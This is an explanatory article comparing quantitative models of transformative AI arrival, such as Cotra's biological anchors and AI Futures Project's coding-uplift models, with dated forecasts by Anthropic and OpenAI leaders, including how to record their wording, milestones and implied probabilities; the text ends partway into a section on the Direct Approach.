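# Comparing models of transformative AI arrival with AI companies' own forecasts

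## What the models and the companies are forecasting

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasts of its arrival come mainly from researchers and AI companies. Researchers use models of computing power, economic growth or the automation of AI research to calculate dates. Companies and their leaders announce when they expect AI to reach a milestone, usually one they have defined themselves.

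Taken at face value, the forecasts of models and companies can be about 25 years apart. In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. In the best-known model based on computing power, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra circulated as a draft in 2020, the median arrival date was 2052, according to Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI.

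Some of the gap is due to the age of the models. Two years after the draft, Cotra's median had come down to 2040, partly because she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative. Newer models give much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think it likely that a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough for a company to do without its human researchers, will arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The rest of the gap has to do with which event each side is forecasting and the form of its forecast.

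### Different milestones

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has the loosest definition of the common terms. It means roughly AI that can do the cognitive work people do, but forecasters define the details differently. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The other terms are more specific, and the table lists one forecast for each.

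| Term | What has to be true | One forecast, and when it was current |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2032 (Eli Lifland's median, December 2025) |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work | January 2035 (Lifland's median, January 2026) |
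| Powerful AI | AI is better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can work alone for long periods and can run in millions of copies | Late 2026 or early 2027 (Anthropic, March 2025) |
| Transformative AI | AI has changed the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 2052 (median of Cotra's model, 2020) |

Anthropic's forecast for powerful AI is the earliest in the table, although powerful AI is one of the most demanding milestones. It has to do nearly everything, whereas an automated coder only has to be good at one kind of work inside one sort of company and could still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running. A forecaster who expects the automated coder in 2032 therefore disagrees with Anthropic by more than the five years between their dates, because Anthropic's date is for a harder milestone.

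Forecasts can put milestones in the same order but differ widely on the time between them. Lifland's two medians are two and a half years apart. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked backwards in late 2025 from Anthropic's date. To meet that date, AI would have to fully automate research engineering by December 2026 and become powerful AI about three and a half months later.

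Powerful AI could arrive before transformative AI, because the first term describes an ability and the second describes an effect. As Redwood Research interprets the term, powerful AI could take over the vast majority of white-collar jobs that can be done remotely, but there might not be enough computing power to do all of them at once. Economic statistics could therefore look fairly ordinary for a while after powerful AI arrives.

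### Two kinds of forecast

A model-based forecast is a date, or a distribution over dates, that somebody has calculated from stated inputs and equations. AI Futures Project published a very small model of this kind in August 2026. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers: at an uplift of 2, a week's programming takes half a week. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, supplied three inputs:

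- present uplift: 2
- uplift at which the automated coder exists: 20
- time for the quantity (uplift − 1) to double: 5 months

The quantity (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives around May 2028.

The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on present uplift, citing a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average answer of 4. The same calculation gives a date of spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04 and autumn 2027 with an uplift of 4. Larger models handle this uncertainty by repeating the calculation many times, each time drawing every input at random from a range their authors find plausible, which produces a spread of dates.

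An explicit model lets readers see what the forecast leaves out. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that its model does not separate research judgement from software engineering and ignores any boost that a growing economy might give back to AI. A reader who thinks one of these omissions matters knows which way to adjust the forecast.

The models also depend partly on opinion. AI Futures Project says that only some of the values in its main model are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Its forecasters also adjust the results. In December 2025 the model, run with Lifland's inputs, predicted that the automated coder would arrive in late 2030. He moved his own median to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

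A company forecast is a public statement by an AI developer or its leaders about when a capability will exist. It typically gives a date and a description of the capability, but no probability or supporting reasoning. In a post about Anthropic's forecast, Redwood Research had to infer the probability from the wording. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, while phrases such as "pretty well on track" sound closer to 25%, and Redwood Research settled on about 50%. Its own estimate of the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 was 6%.

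How strongly the outcome will favour either forecast depends on the probability Anthropic had in mind, which is missing. Suppose it was 50%. If powerful AI does not appear on time, that would favour Redwood Research's 6% by less than two to one (94 to 50), which is weak evidence. If it does appear, that would favour Anthropic by more than eight to one (50 to 6). If Anthropic meant 25%, both ratios would be smaller, and a miss would be very weak evidence.

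The two kinds of forecast can also differ in their assumptions. Since August 2026, AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anthropic's forecast has no such condition, so a government-ordered pause would make it wrong but would leave AI Futures Project's forecast untested.

### Dates, medians and distributions

A probability distribution shows how likely a forecaster thinks each possible arrival date is. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra's 2020 model gives transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, leaving 22% for later dates or never. The median, the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, is 2052. The median alone doesn't show the chance of a much earlier arrival, which the model puts at 10% by 2031.

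This suggests comparing the forecasts in the opening example by the probability each gives for the same date. Redwood Research interprets Anthropic's forecast as a probability of about 50% by early 2027, while Cotra's model gives a probability below 8% by then. The two probabilities are still for different events.

Distributions over arrival dates usually have a long late tail, because arrival cannot happen in the past but could happen very late. Lifland's December 2025 distribution for the automated coder, for example, gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085.

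With that shape, the mode, or single most likely year, comes before the median, and confusing the two misleads readers. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI overtaking human researchers in 2027, which was their most likely year, but their medians were later. When the group released its new model, several newspapers reported a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the newspapers had compared the old mode with the new model's result when every input was set to its median value. Kokotajlo's actual median for top-expert-dominating AI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

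The result the papers took from the new model was not a median either. Running a model once with median inputs can give a different date from the median of all its runs. Suppose two stages of development must happen one after the other, and each is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years. The median for each stage is 2 years, so a run with median inputs gives 4 years. The nine equally likely combinations give totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the median total is 10 years.

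### What the models measure

Most models need a measure of AI progress. One such measure is effective compute, which is the computation used to train a system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a company trains a new system with four times as much computation as its last one, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third, effective compute has risen twelvefold.

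A time horizon measures ability more directly, by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* specifies that this person is like a new hire or freelancer with little background on the project, since someone who knew the code would be quicker. The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. In late 2025 Redwood Research extrapolated METR's trend to 16 hours by the end of 2026, but to only 3 hours if the AI had to succeed 80% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

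To get a date from this trend, a forecaster also has to choose what horizon an automated coder would need, and the choice isn't obvious. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one, at 80% reliability. Over about three months, that change and faster measured progress moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

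In the research feedback loop, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Coding uplift, the speedup AI gives to programming, is only one part of this loop. If programming takes half of a research team's time and AI doubles the speed of programming, the whole project goes only a third faster, because the other half of the work takes as long as before.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much AI was speeding up research inside a company. As Lifland and colleagues report it, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the baseline period as March 2024 to October 2025. Lifland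 and colleagues convert the estimate into a speedup of 1.7 times from AI alone. At that pace, a year's progress takes about seven months, and the better AI that results can speed up further research. This feedback loop can also weaken if good ideas get harder to find or experiments have to wait for computing power. Outsiders can check little of METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

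### Why compare them, and how

People are already making decisions based on these dates. Anthropic attached its forecast to six policy requests, including tighter export controls on chips and 50 gigawatts of new dedicated power by 2027. The power target makes much more sense if powerful AI is two years away than if it is twenty-five. A safety research programme that starts in 2026 and produces results in mid-2032 has an even chance of finishing before the automated coder arrives under Lifland's December 2025 distribution, but would be five years too late under Anthropic's date. An investor with a five-year loan on a data centre needs the probability of arrival within five years, which a median does not provide.

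A late median is also a poor reason to ignore early dates. Redwood Research rejected Anthropic's forecast but still thought a 6% chance by early 2027 was high enough to be very concerning.

To compare the two kinds of forecast fairly, it helps to take things in this order:

1. Record what each company has forecast, with the date of the statement, the milestone and any probability.
2. Work out what the models imply, starting with computing power, then economic growth, then the automation of coding and AI research.
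3. Convert the forecasts to the same milestone.
4. Find the assumptions that account for whatever gap is left.
5. Check earlier forecasts of both kinds against what happened.
6. Ask what each forecaster stands to gain, what they know that others don't, and how far they all rely on the same data.
7. Weight the forecasts and combine them.

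## Recording what each company has forecast

Anthropic gave the firmest version of its forecast in the blog post announcing its submission to the White House, where it said it expects powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In the submission itself, dated 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". This wording is less certain, and its date range ends about eight months later. Anyone who compares a model with Anthropic's forecast has to choose which version to use.

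### Seven fields

A forecast record is a short entry that keeps such differences visible. It has seven fields:

1. the exact wording, with its hedges, from the original document or a transcript
2. the speaker, and whether they were speaking for the company
3. the event, in the speaker's own terms
4. the date of the statement and the date forecast, both as calendar dates
5. any conditions, such as continued growth in computing power
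6. whether the statement is a prediction or a goal
7. the implied probability

Copying the wording first helps because the other fields are interpretations of it. The probability comes last because it depends on all the other fields. If the speaker gave a number, that number is recorded. If not, the entry is a range, with a note of who chose it. A field stays blank if the statement doesn't give enough information to fill it.

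In a March 2025 blog post, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The entry records this as an unconditional prediction by the company, which credits its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Redwood Research takes "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, or the first half on a charitable reading, and puts the implied probability at about 50%.

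The forecast event needs more care to record because its definition varies between sources. Amodei's original definition of powerful AI requires that its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The lists of properties in the blog post and the submission include neither requirement, although the submission does use Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which suggests a large number of copies. A highly capable system that was too expensive to run in more than a few copies would meet the 2025 lists but not the original definition.

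### How Anthropic's wording changed

Amodei originally defined powerful AI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he wrote that "it could come as early as 2026" but that it could also take much longer. He then set timing aside and assumed it would come reasonably soon, because the essay is about the five to ten years after it arrives. The essay therefore gives an earliest date but no central estimate. Anthropic's blog post nevertheless cites the essay as its source for saying "we expect", which Redwood Research points out is a substantially stronger claim.

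The submission also contains an unhedged sentence: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." The administration's term ends in January 2029. Redwood Research interprets the sentence as giving a probability of maybe 80% that powerful AI will be built by then, and so probably a fairly high probability by mid-2027. But it thinks the sentence could be consistent with a probability of only about 25% by early 2027.

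A rough calculation shows how 80% and 25% can both be true. If there is no chance of powerful AI before October 2026, and an 80% chance spread evenly over the 28 months from then through January 2029, each month adds about 2.9 percentage points. The probability reaches 20% by the end of April 2027, about 26% by the end of June and about 43% by the end of the year.

Anthropic's probability for roughly the same date therefore depends a good deal on which sentence one copies down:

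| Wording | Implied probability of powerful AI by mid-2027 |
|---|---|
| "could come as early as 2026" (essay, 2024) | Not fixed; even 10% would justify the sentence |
| "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (submission, 2025) | 25% or more, on Redwood Research's reading of "could" |
| "will be built during this Administration" (submission, 2025) | About 26%, if the chance is even across the months |
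| "we expect" (blog post, 2025) | 50% or more |

In March 2025 Amodei also made two predictions about code, which Redwood Research quotes. He thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (June to September 2025), and said that in twelve months (March 2026) "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. His wording suggests a probability above 50% for the first prediction and below 50% for the second. The quoted sentences don't specify whose code he meant, so it is hard to define exactly what he predicted.

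In January 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, and presented this as a repeat of what he had written in 2024. His earliest date in October 2024 was 2026, which was then between 15 and 26 months away. One to two years from January 2026 is January 2027 to January 2028, so the earliest date had moved from some point in 2026 to the start of 2027.

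The same essay distinguishes a "decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years from a "very strong chance" in the next few. Neither phrase has an agreed probability. Entering 25–50% for the first and 75–95% for the second would be reasonable, provided the record makes clear that these are the reader's estimates, not Amodei's. Amodei also cautioned that nothing in the essay "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". This is hard to reconcile with "very strong chance", so the record should include both statements.

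In June 2026 Amodei added an explicit condition to the forecast, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws continue for "only a year or two longer". Scaling laws are the observed pattern in which AI gets predictably better as developers use more computing power to train it. To compare this with an unconditional forecast, a reader has to estimate how likely the scaling laws are to continue. Someone who gives them an 80% chance of holding for two more years, and reads "likely" as 70%, gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% by mid-2028, plus a little for the chance that powerful AI arrives even if they don't hold.

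Between March 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic's forecast moved from around the start of 2027 to between mid-2027 and mid-2028, a delay of about a year in fifteen months. Recording each forecast only as "a year or two away" would hide that delay.

All of these statements come from Amodei or from documents that rely on him. Redwood Research knew of nobody else at Anthropic with timelines as short, apart from co-founder Jack Clark, though it thought many employees had timelines that were only somewhat longer. The speaker field should therefore contain "Anthropic" or "Amodei", not "Anthropic's researchers".

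### Jack Clark's forecast for the end of 2028

Clark (2026) estimated in *Import AI 455*, the 4 May issue of his newsletter, about a 60% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. If pressed for a 2027 figure, he would say 30%. He did not expect it in 2026.

These figures give a rough median of around the end of August 2028, if the probability rises steadily from 30% at the end of 2027 to 60% at the end of 2028. It would be a mistake to assume the same steady rise in 2029, because Clark wrote that if automated AI research has not arrived by the end of 2028, this will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in the current way of building AI, which human invention would have to fix. Much of his remaining 40% presumably falls well after 2028.

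He also said the probability was not higher because research needs some creativity that AI has not yet shown in a major way, though he thinks AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. He expects a demonstration with a smaller model before one at the frontier, since frontier models cost much more and take the hard work of a great many people. The smaller-model demonstration needs a separate record, because it could easily happen in 2027 without the main forecast coming true.

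Three days later, Clark gave a different version of the forecast in an interview published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He said it was "more likely than not" that by the end of 2028 one could tell an AI system "Make a better version of yourself" and it would do so completely autonomously. "More likely than not" is less precise than 60%. The event is also a little harder, because the successor has to be better, while the newsletter's forecast was only that the system could train one. The newsletter is the better source to record because it has the numbers and the reasoning. The Axios interview is useful for checking that Clark stands by the date in conversation.

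Clark heads the Anthropic Institute, the company's research group on AI's effects on society, but his 60% is a personal estimate based mainly on public information, not a company forecast. In January Amodei had written that the same kind of event "may be only 1–2 years away", which means by January 2028. Clark gave a probability of 30% for almost the same date, and a phrase like Amodei's can reflect a probability that modest.

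### OpenAI's dates are goals

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called these "internal goals and goal timelines" and said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Sam Altman, the chief executive, called both "plausible" and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before."

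A goal is what somebody is trying to do, which may differ from what they predict will happen. If March 2028 passes without an automated AI researcher, a person who predicted one by then was wrong, but a company that aimed for one has only missed its goal. Goals also vary widely in their chances of success. One manager might set a deadline with a 30% chance of being met because a tight deadline makes people work faster, while another commits only to dates that are nearly certain. Readers therefore can't tell from the date alone how likely the manager thought success was.

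Estimating a probability from a goal requires separate statements of belief. "Plausible" is one, but it could mean almost any probability from 10% upwards. Later in the livestream, while explaining OpenAI's commitments to spend about $1.4 trillion on data centres, Altman referred to Pachocki's work coming to fruition, "which we think it will". That sounds like more than 50%, but he gave no date. Redwood Research found it unclear how far the March 2028 date was a prediction and how far it was an ambitious goal.

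The difference matters when someone converts the goal into a median. Suppose OpenAI privately gave the automated AI researcher a 25% chance of arriving by March 2028, 29 months after the livestream, and each month carried the same chance of arrival if it had not yet happened. The probability would reach 50% only after about 70 months, in August 2031. Recording March 2028 as the median would be more than three years too early.

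OpenAI has also changed its description of the intern since October 2025. Pachocki originally described it as something that would meaningfully speed up OpenAI's researchers by using a large amount of computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same post announced that OpenAI had reached the goal by its own measurements. A definition published with the result is a weaker test than one published beforehand, so the record should keep the October wording as the forecast and list the later definition separately.

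The description of the automated AI researcher has also changed. In October 2025 Pachocki wanted a system that could autonomously deliver larger research projects. In September 2026 OpenAI described its aim as an automated researcher that works under human supervision, while Fortune (2026) described the target as a system that could set its own research questions. A system could meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others.

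In the September post, OpenAI also said that it would slow or stop development if continuing posed an unacceptable safety risk, and it had recently paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. It still described itself as making strong progress towards March 2028.

Pachocki also said in the livestream that OpenAI believed it was possible that superintelligence, AI smarter than people in many critical respects, was less than a decade away. "Possible" implies almost no minimum probability, so nearly any outcome would be consistent with the prediction.

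### Statements without dates

Some statements sound like forecasts but are too vague to record. In a June 2026 post reported by Fortune (2026), Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro warned that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner" than expected. In an OpenAI forum discussion that spring, a speaker expected "extremely capable models quite soon" but acknowledged that the company might hit a wall. Neither statement gives a date, and "extremely capable" does not identify an event.

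Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is a similar case in Clark's survey of the industry. Clark calls it the most circumspect of the three biggest developers and quotes its position that automation of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) "should be done when feasible". This recommendation covers only one kind of research and gives no date. Recording it as a long timeline would be wrong, because a developer can avoid naming dates and still expect AI to advance quickly.

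The table below covers dated statements from Anthropic and OpenAI. It would also need to cover Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft to show what AI companies in general expect, or how many of them disagree with short timelines.

### The records and the commonest errors

When a speaker gave no number, the probability in the table is an interpretation of their wording. The probabilities for the submission and the blog post follow Redwood Research's interpretations.

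| Speaker and date | Wording | Event | Forecast date | Implied probability | Conditions | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | Not fixed | None | Prediction |
| Anthropic, submission, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as" | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest | 25% or more | Current research trends | Prediction |
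| Anthropic, submission, March 2025 | "will be built during this Administration" | Powerful AI | By January 2029 | About 80% | None | Prediction |
| Anthropic, blog post, March 2025 | "we expect" | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | About 50% or more | None | Prediction |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "I think we'll be there" | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Over 50% | None | Prediction |
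| Amodei, March 2025 | "we may be in a world" | AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | 25–50% | None | Prediction |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | "plausible" | AI research intern | September 2026 | Not fixed | None | Goal |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | "plausible" | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not fixed | Acceptable safety risk (added September 2026) | Goal |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | "possible" | Superintelligence | Before late 2035 | Not fixed | None | Prediction |
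| Amodei, January 2026 | "decent chance" | Powerful AI | By January 2028 | 25–50% | None | Prediction |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "very strong chance" | Powerful AI | Next few years | 75–95% | None | Prediction |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "may be only 1–2 years away" | AI autonomously builds the next generation of AI | By January 2028 | 25–50% | None | Prediction |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "will disrupt" | AI disrupts half of entry-level white-collar jobs | January 2027 to January 2031 | Over 50% | None | Prediction |
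| Clark, May 2026 | "~60% chance" | A frontier model can train its successor autonomously | End of 2028 | 60% (30% for 2027) | None | Prediction |
| Amodei, June 2026 | "likely" | Powerful AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Over 50% if the condition holds | Scaling laws continue | Prediction |

The most common error is probably to read an "as early as" date as a median. Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, so he could honestly have said in December 2025 that it might come "as early as 2027", although his median was five years later.

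It is also easy to mistake a company's goal for a prediction. After the October livestream, The Information wrote of Pachocki's "very specific prediction" about what OpenAI "expects to have". The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* used "plans" and "aims", which is closer to what he said.

Headlines can also change the event being forecast. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* has "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028" in its headline, but in the article Altman says he would rather explain OpenAI's own target than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

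Quotations can also omit a speaker's hedges. According to the transcript, Altman hoped for "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* leaves "sort of" out of the quotation, which matters a little when people later argue about whether such an intern exists.

Numbers and dates that look like forecasts may not be forecasts. The 50% in Amodei's statement about entry-level jobs is a share of jobs, and he gave no probability for it. In the same essay, he asks readers to imagine a country of geniuses appearing in about 2027. That date is part of a thought experiment, but a careless reader could easily record it as his median forecast.

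It is also easy to count one forecast several times. The company's submission and blog post both refer readers back to Amodei's 2024 essay, so the three should not be counted as independent forecasts of powerful AI around 2027. Each document should have its own record, because the wording differs, with a note that they share an origin.

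## Estimating arrival dates from computing power

Computing power is a convenient basis for a forecast because it is easy to measure and has grown fairly steadily. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when an AI developer could first afford enough computing power to train a transformative model. Answering this requires estimating how much computation the training would need with 2020 methods and when a developer could pay for it.

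The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10²⁶ FLOP is three orders of magnitude more.

### Six biological anchors

Nobody knew how much computation a transformative model would need, so Cotra started from the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence. She made six estimates, which she called anchors, of the computation needed to produce something similar.

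The lifetime anchor counts the operations a brain performs while a person grows up. At Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total is about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 32. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* explains that the anchor's median is much higher, at 10²⁸, because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts and because a very low requirement would mean that companies could already have built transformative AI.

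The evolution anchor counts the operations performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons. At about 3 × 10²⁴ operations per second for roughly a billion years, the total is 10⁴¹ operations.

Three neural network anchors assume a model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. If built like the networks of 2020, it would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The cost of training is then:

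training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per sample × number of samples

The middle term is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. That might be a second for predicting the next word, but months for learning to master new skills. This was Cotra's greatest uncertainty, so she used three ranges: short (up to 1,000 seconds), medium (up to a million seconds, or 12 days) and long (up to a billion seconds, or 32 years). Bigger models need more samples. With about one sample per parameter and a typical short horizon of 32 seconds, training takes 10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10³² FLOP.

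The genome anchor keeps the brain-like running cost but assumes only as many parameters as there are bytes in the human genome.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
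| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | Higher still | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements. (Epoch AI's summary swaps the short-horizon and long-horizon weights.) She also ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train the game-playing system AlphaStar for about $1 million, and gave less probability to those below 10²⁷ FLOP, because some company would probably have built transformative AI already if so little computing power were enough. Cotra assumed that if none of the anchors was enough (the last row), transformative AI would not arrive this century, so the model's probability of arrival by 2100 can't exceed 90%.

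### When somebody can afford it

Cotra assumed that from 2025 onwards the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for training every two to three years. If that halving takes 2.5 years, a developer could afford about 2.5 times as much effective compute each year as the year before (1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5).

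The probability of arrival by a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that a developer could afford by then. For example, a budget of 10³³ FLOP at 2020 efficiency would cover half of the genome anchor's distribution, more than half of the short-horizon one and nearly all of the lifetime one. Repeating this calculation for every year produced the median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

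When Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she also raised her probability of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%, mainly because she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. Two years later she thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, because that would speed up everything else. An AI that mainly writes code may not need to learn new skills efficiently, which made short horizons more plausible. She also gave weight to a computing requirement close to that of a language model scaled up to roughly brain size.

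She also revised her dates because her figure for computation per dollar in 2020 had been almost ten times too low. At growth of 2.5 times a year, correcting the figure brings every date forward by only about two and a half years, so most of the revision came from her other changes.

Both medians are now out of date, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, and she said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the actual gain at 200% a year, against the 30% she expected. It also describes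 how John Crox reran a later model by Tom Davidson, which builds on Cotra's and adds the research feedback loop. Using growth rates measured by Epoch AI, the rerun gave an arrival date of 2030.

### The compute-gap formula

A single formula captures the core of these models:

years to arrival = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ (log₁₀ of yearly compute growth + log₁₀ of yearly algorithmic gain)

The gap is the difference, in orders of magnitude, between the computation used in the largest training run so far and the computation needed to train transformative AI. If training computation grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the gap closes by 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude takes about 5.6 years to close, and a gap of 9 takes about 8.3.

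Training computation has grown fourfold a year on average over the past decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). The threefold yearly gain from better algorithms comes from work on language models up to 2023, which Ho summarised in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, gives a higher growth rate for the training computation of leading language models, at fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives a higher figure for the yearly gain from better algorithms and data, with a best guess of 10 times and an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

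| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Years to close 6 orders | Years to close 9 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| 5× | 2× | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 5× | 3× | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| 5× | 10× | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 5× | 50× | 2.5 | 3.8 |

To estimate a date, the requirement and the starting point have to assume the same algorithms. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Five years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year make that run equivalent to one 243 times as large with 2020 algorithms, which leaves a gap of 5.4 orders of magnitude. If computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the gap closes in 4.6 years, in early 2030.

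The same calculation gives late 2031 if algorithms improve twofold a year and early 2027 if they improve tenfold. If they improved fiftyfold a year, Grok 4 would already have passed the requirement. Since transformative AI did not arrive in 2025, either algorithms have not improved that fast or the requirement is higher than this anchor.

Evidence on how fast algorithms improve is poor. Epoch AI's best guess matches the median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), but the individual estimates in that paper range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, and its authors consider the method quite unreliable. Estimates also vary with what researchers measure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimates that the computation needed to match an existing capability falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Reaching new capabilities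 may depend much less on algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which leaves out reasoning models, attributes advances at the frontier mainly to computation, which grew almost 5,000-fold. Algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5.

The formula also treats its two growth rates as independent, which they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Innovations that helped equally at every scale together added only a factor of 2.6. If this pattern holds for much larger models, slower growth in computation would also slow algorithmic gains. If compute growth fell from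 fivefold to twofold a year, closing a gap of 6 orders of magnitude would take 7.7 years with algorithms still improving threefold a year, but 12.6 years if they improved only 1.5-fold. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying their results to current models is a long extrapolation.

### The Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed a way to estimate the computing power needed for transformative AI without comparing it to the human brain. Their Direct Approach starts from a scaling law, an equation that uses a language model's number of parameters and amount of training data to estimate how well it will predict text. Some prediction error is unavoidable because human writing isn't fully predictable. The rest measures how much the model's writing differs from a person's.

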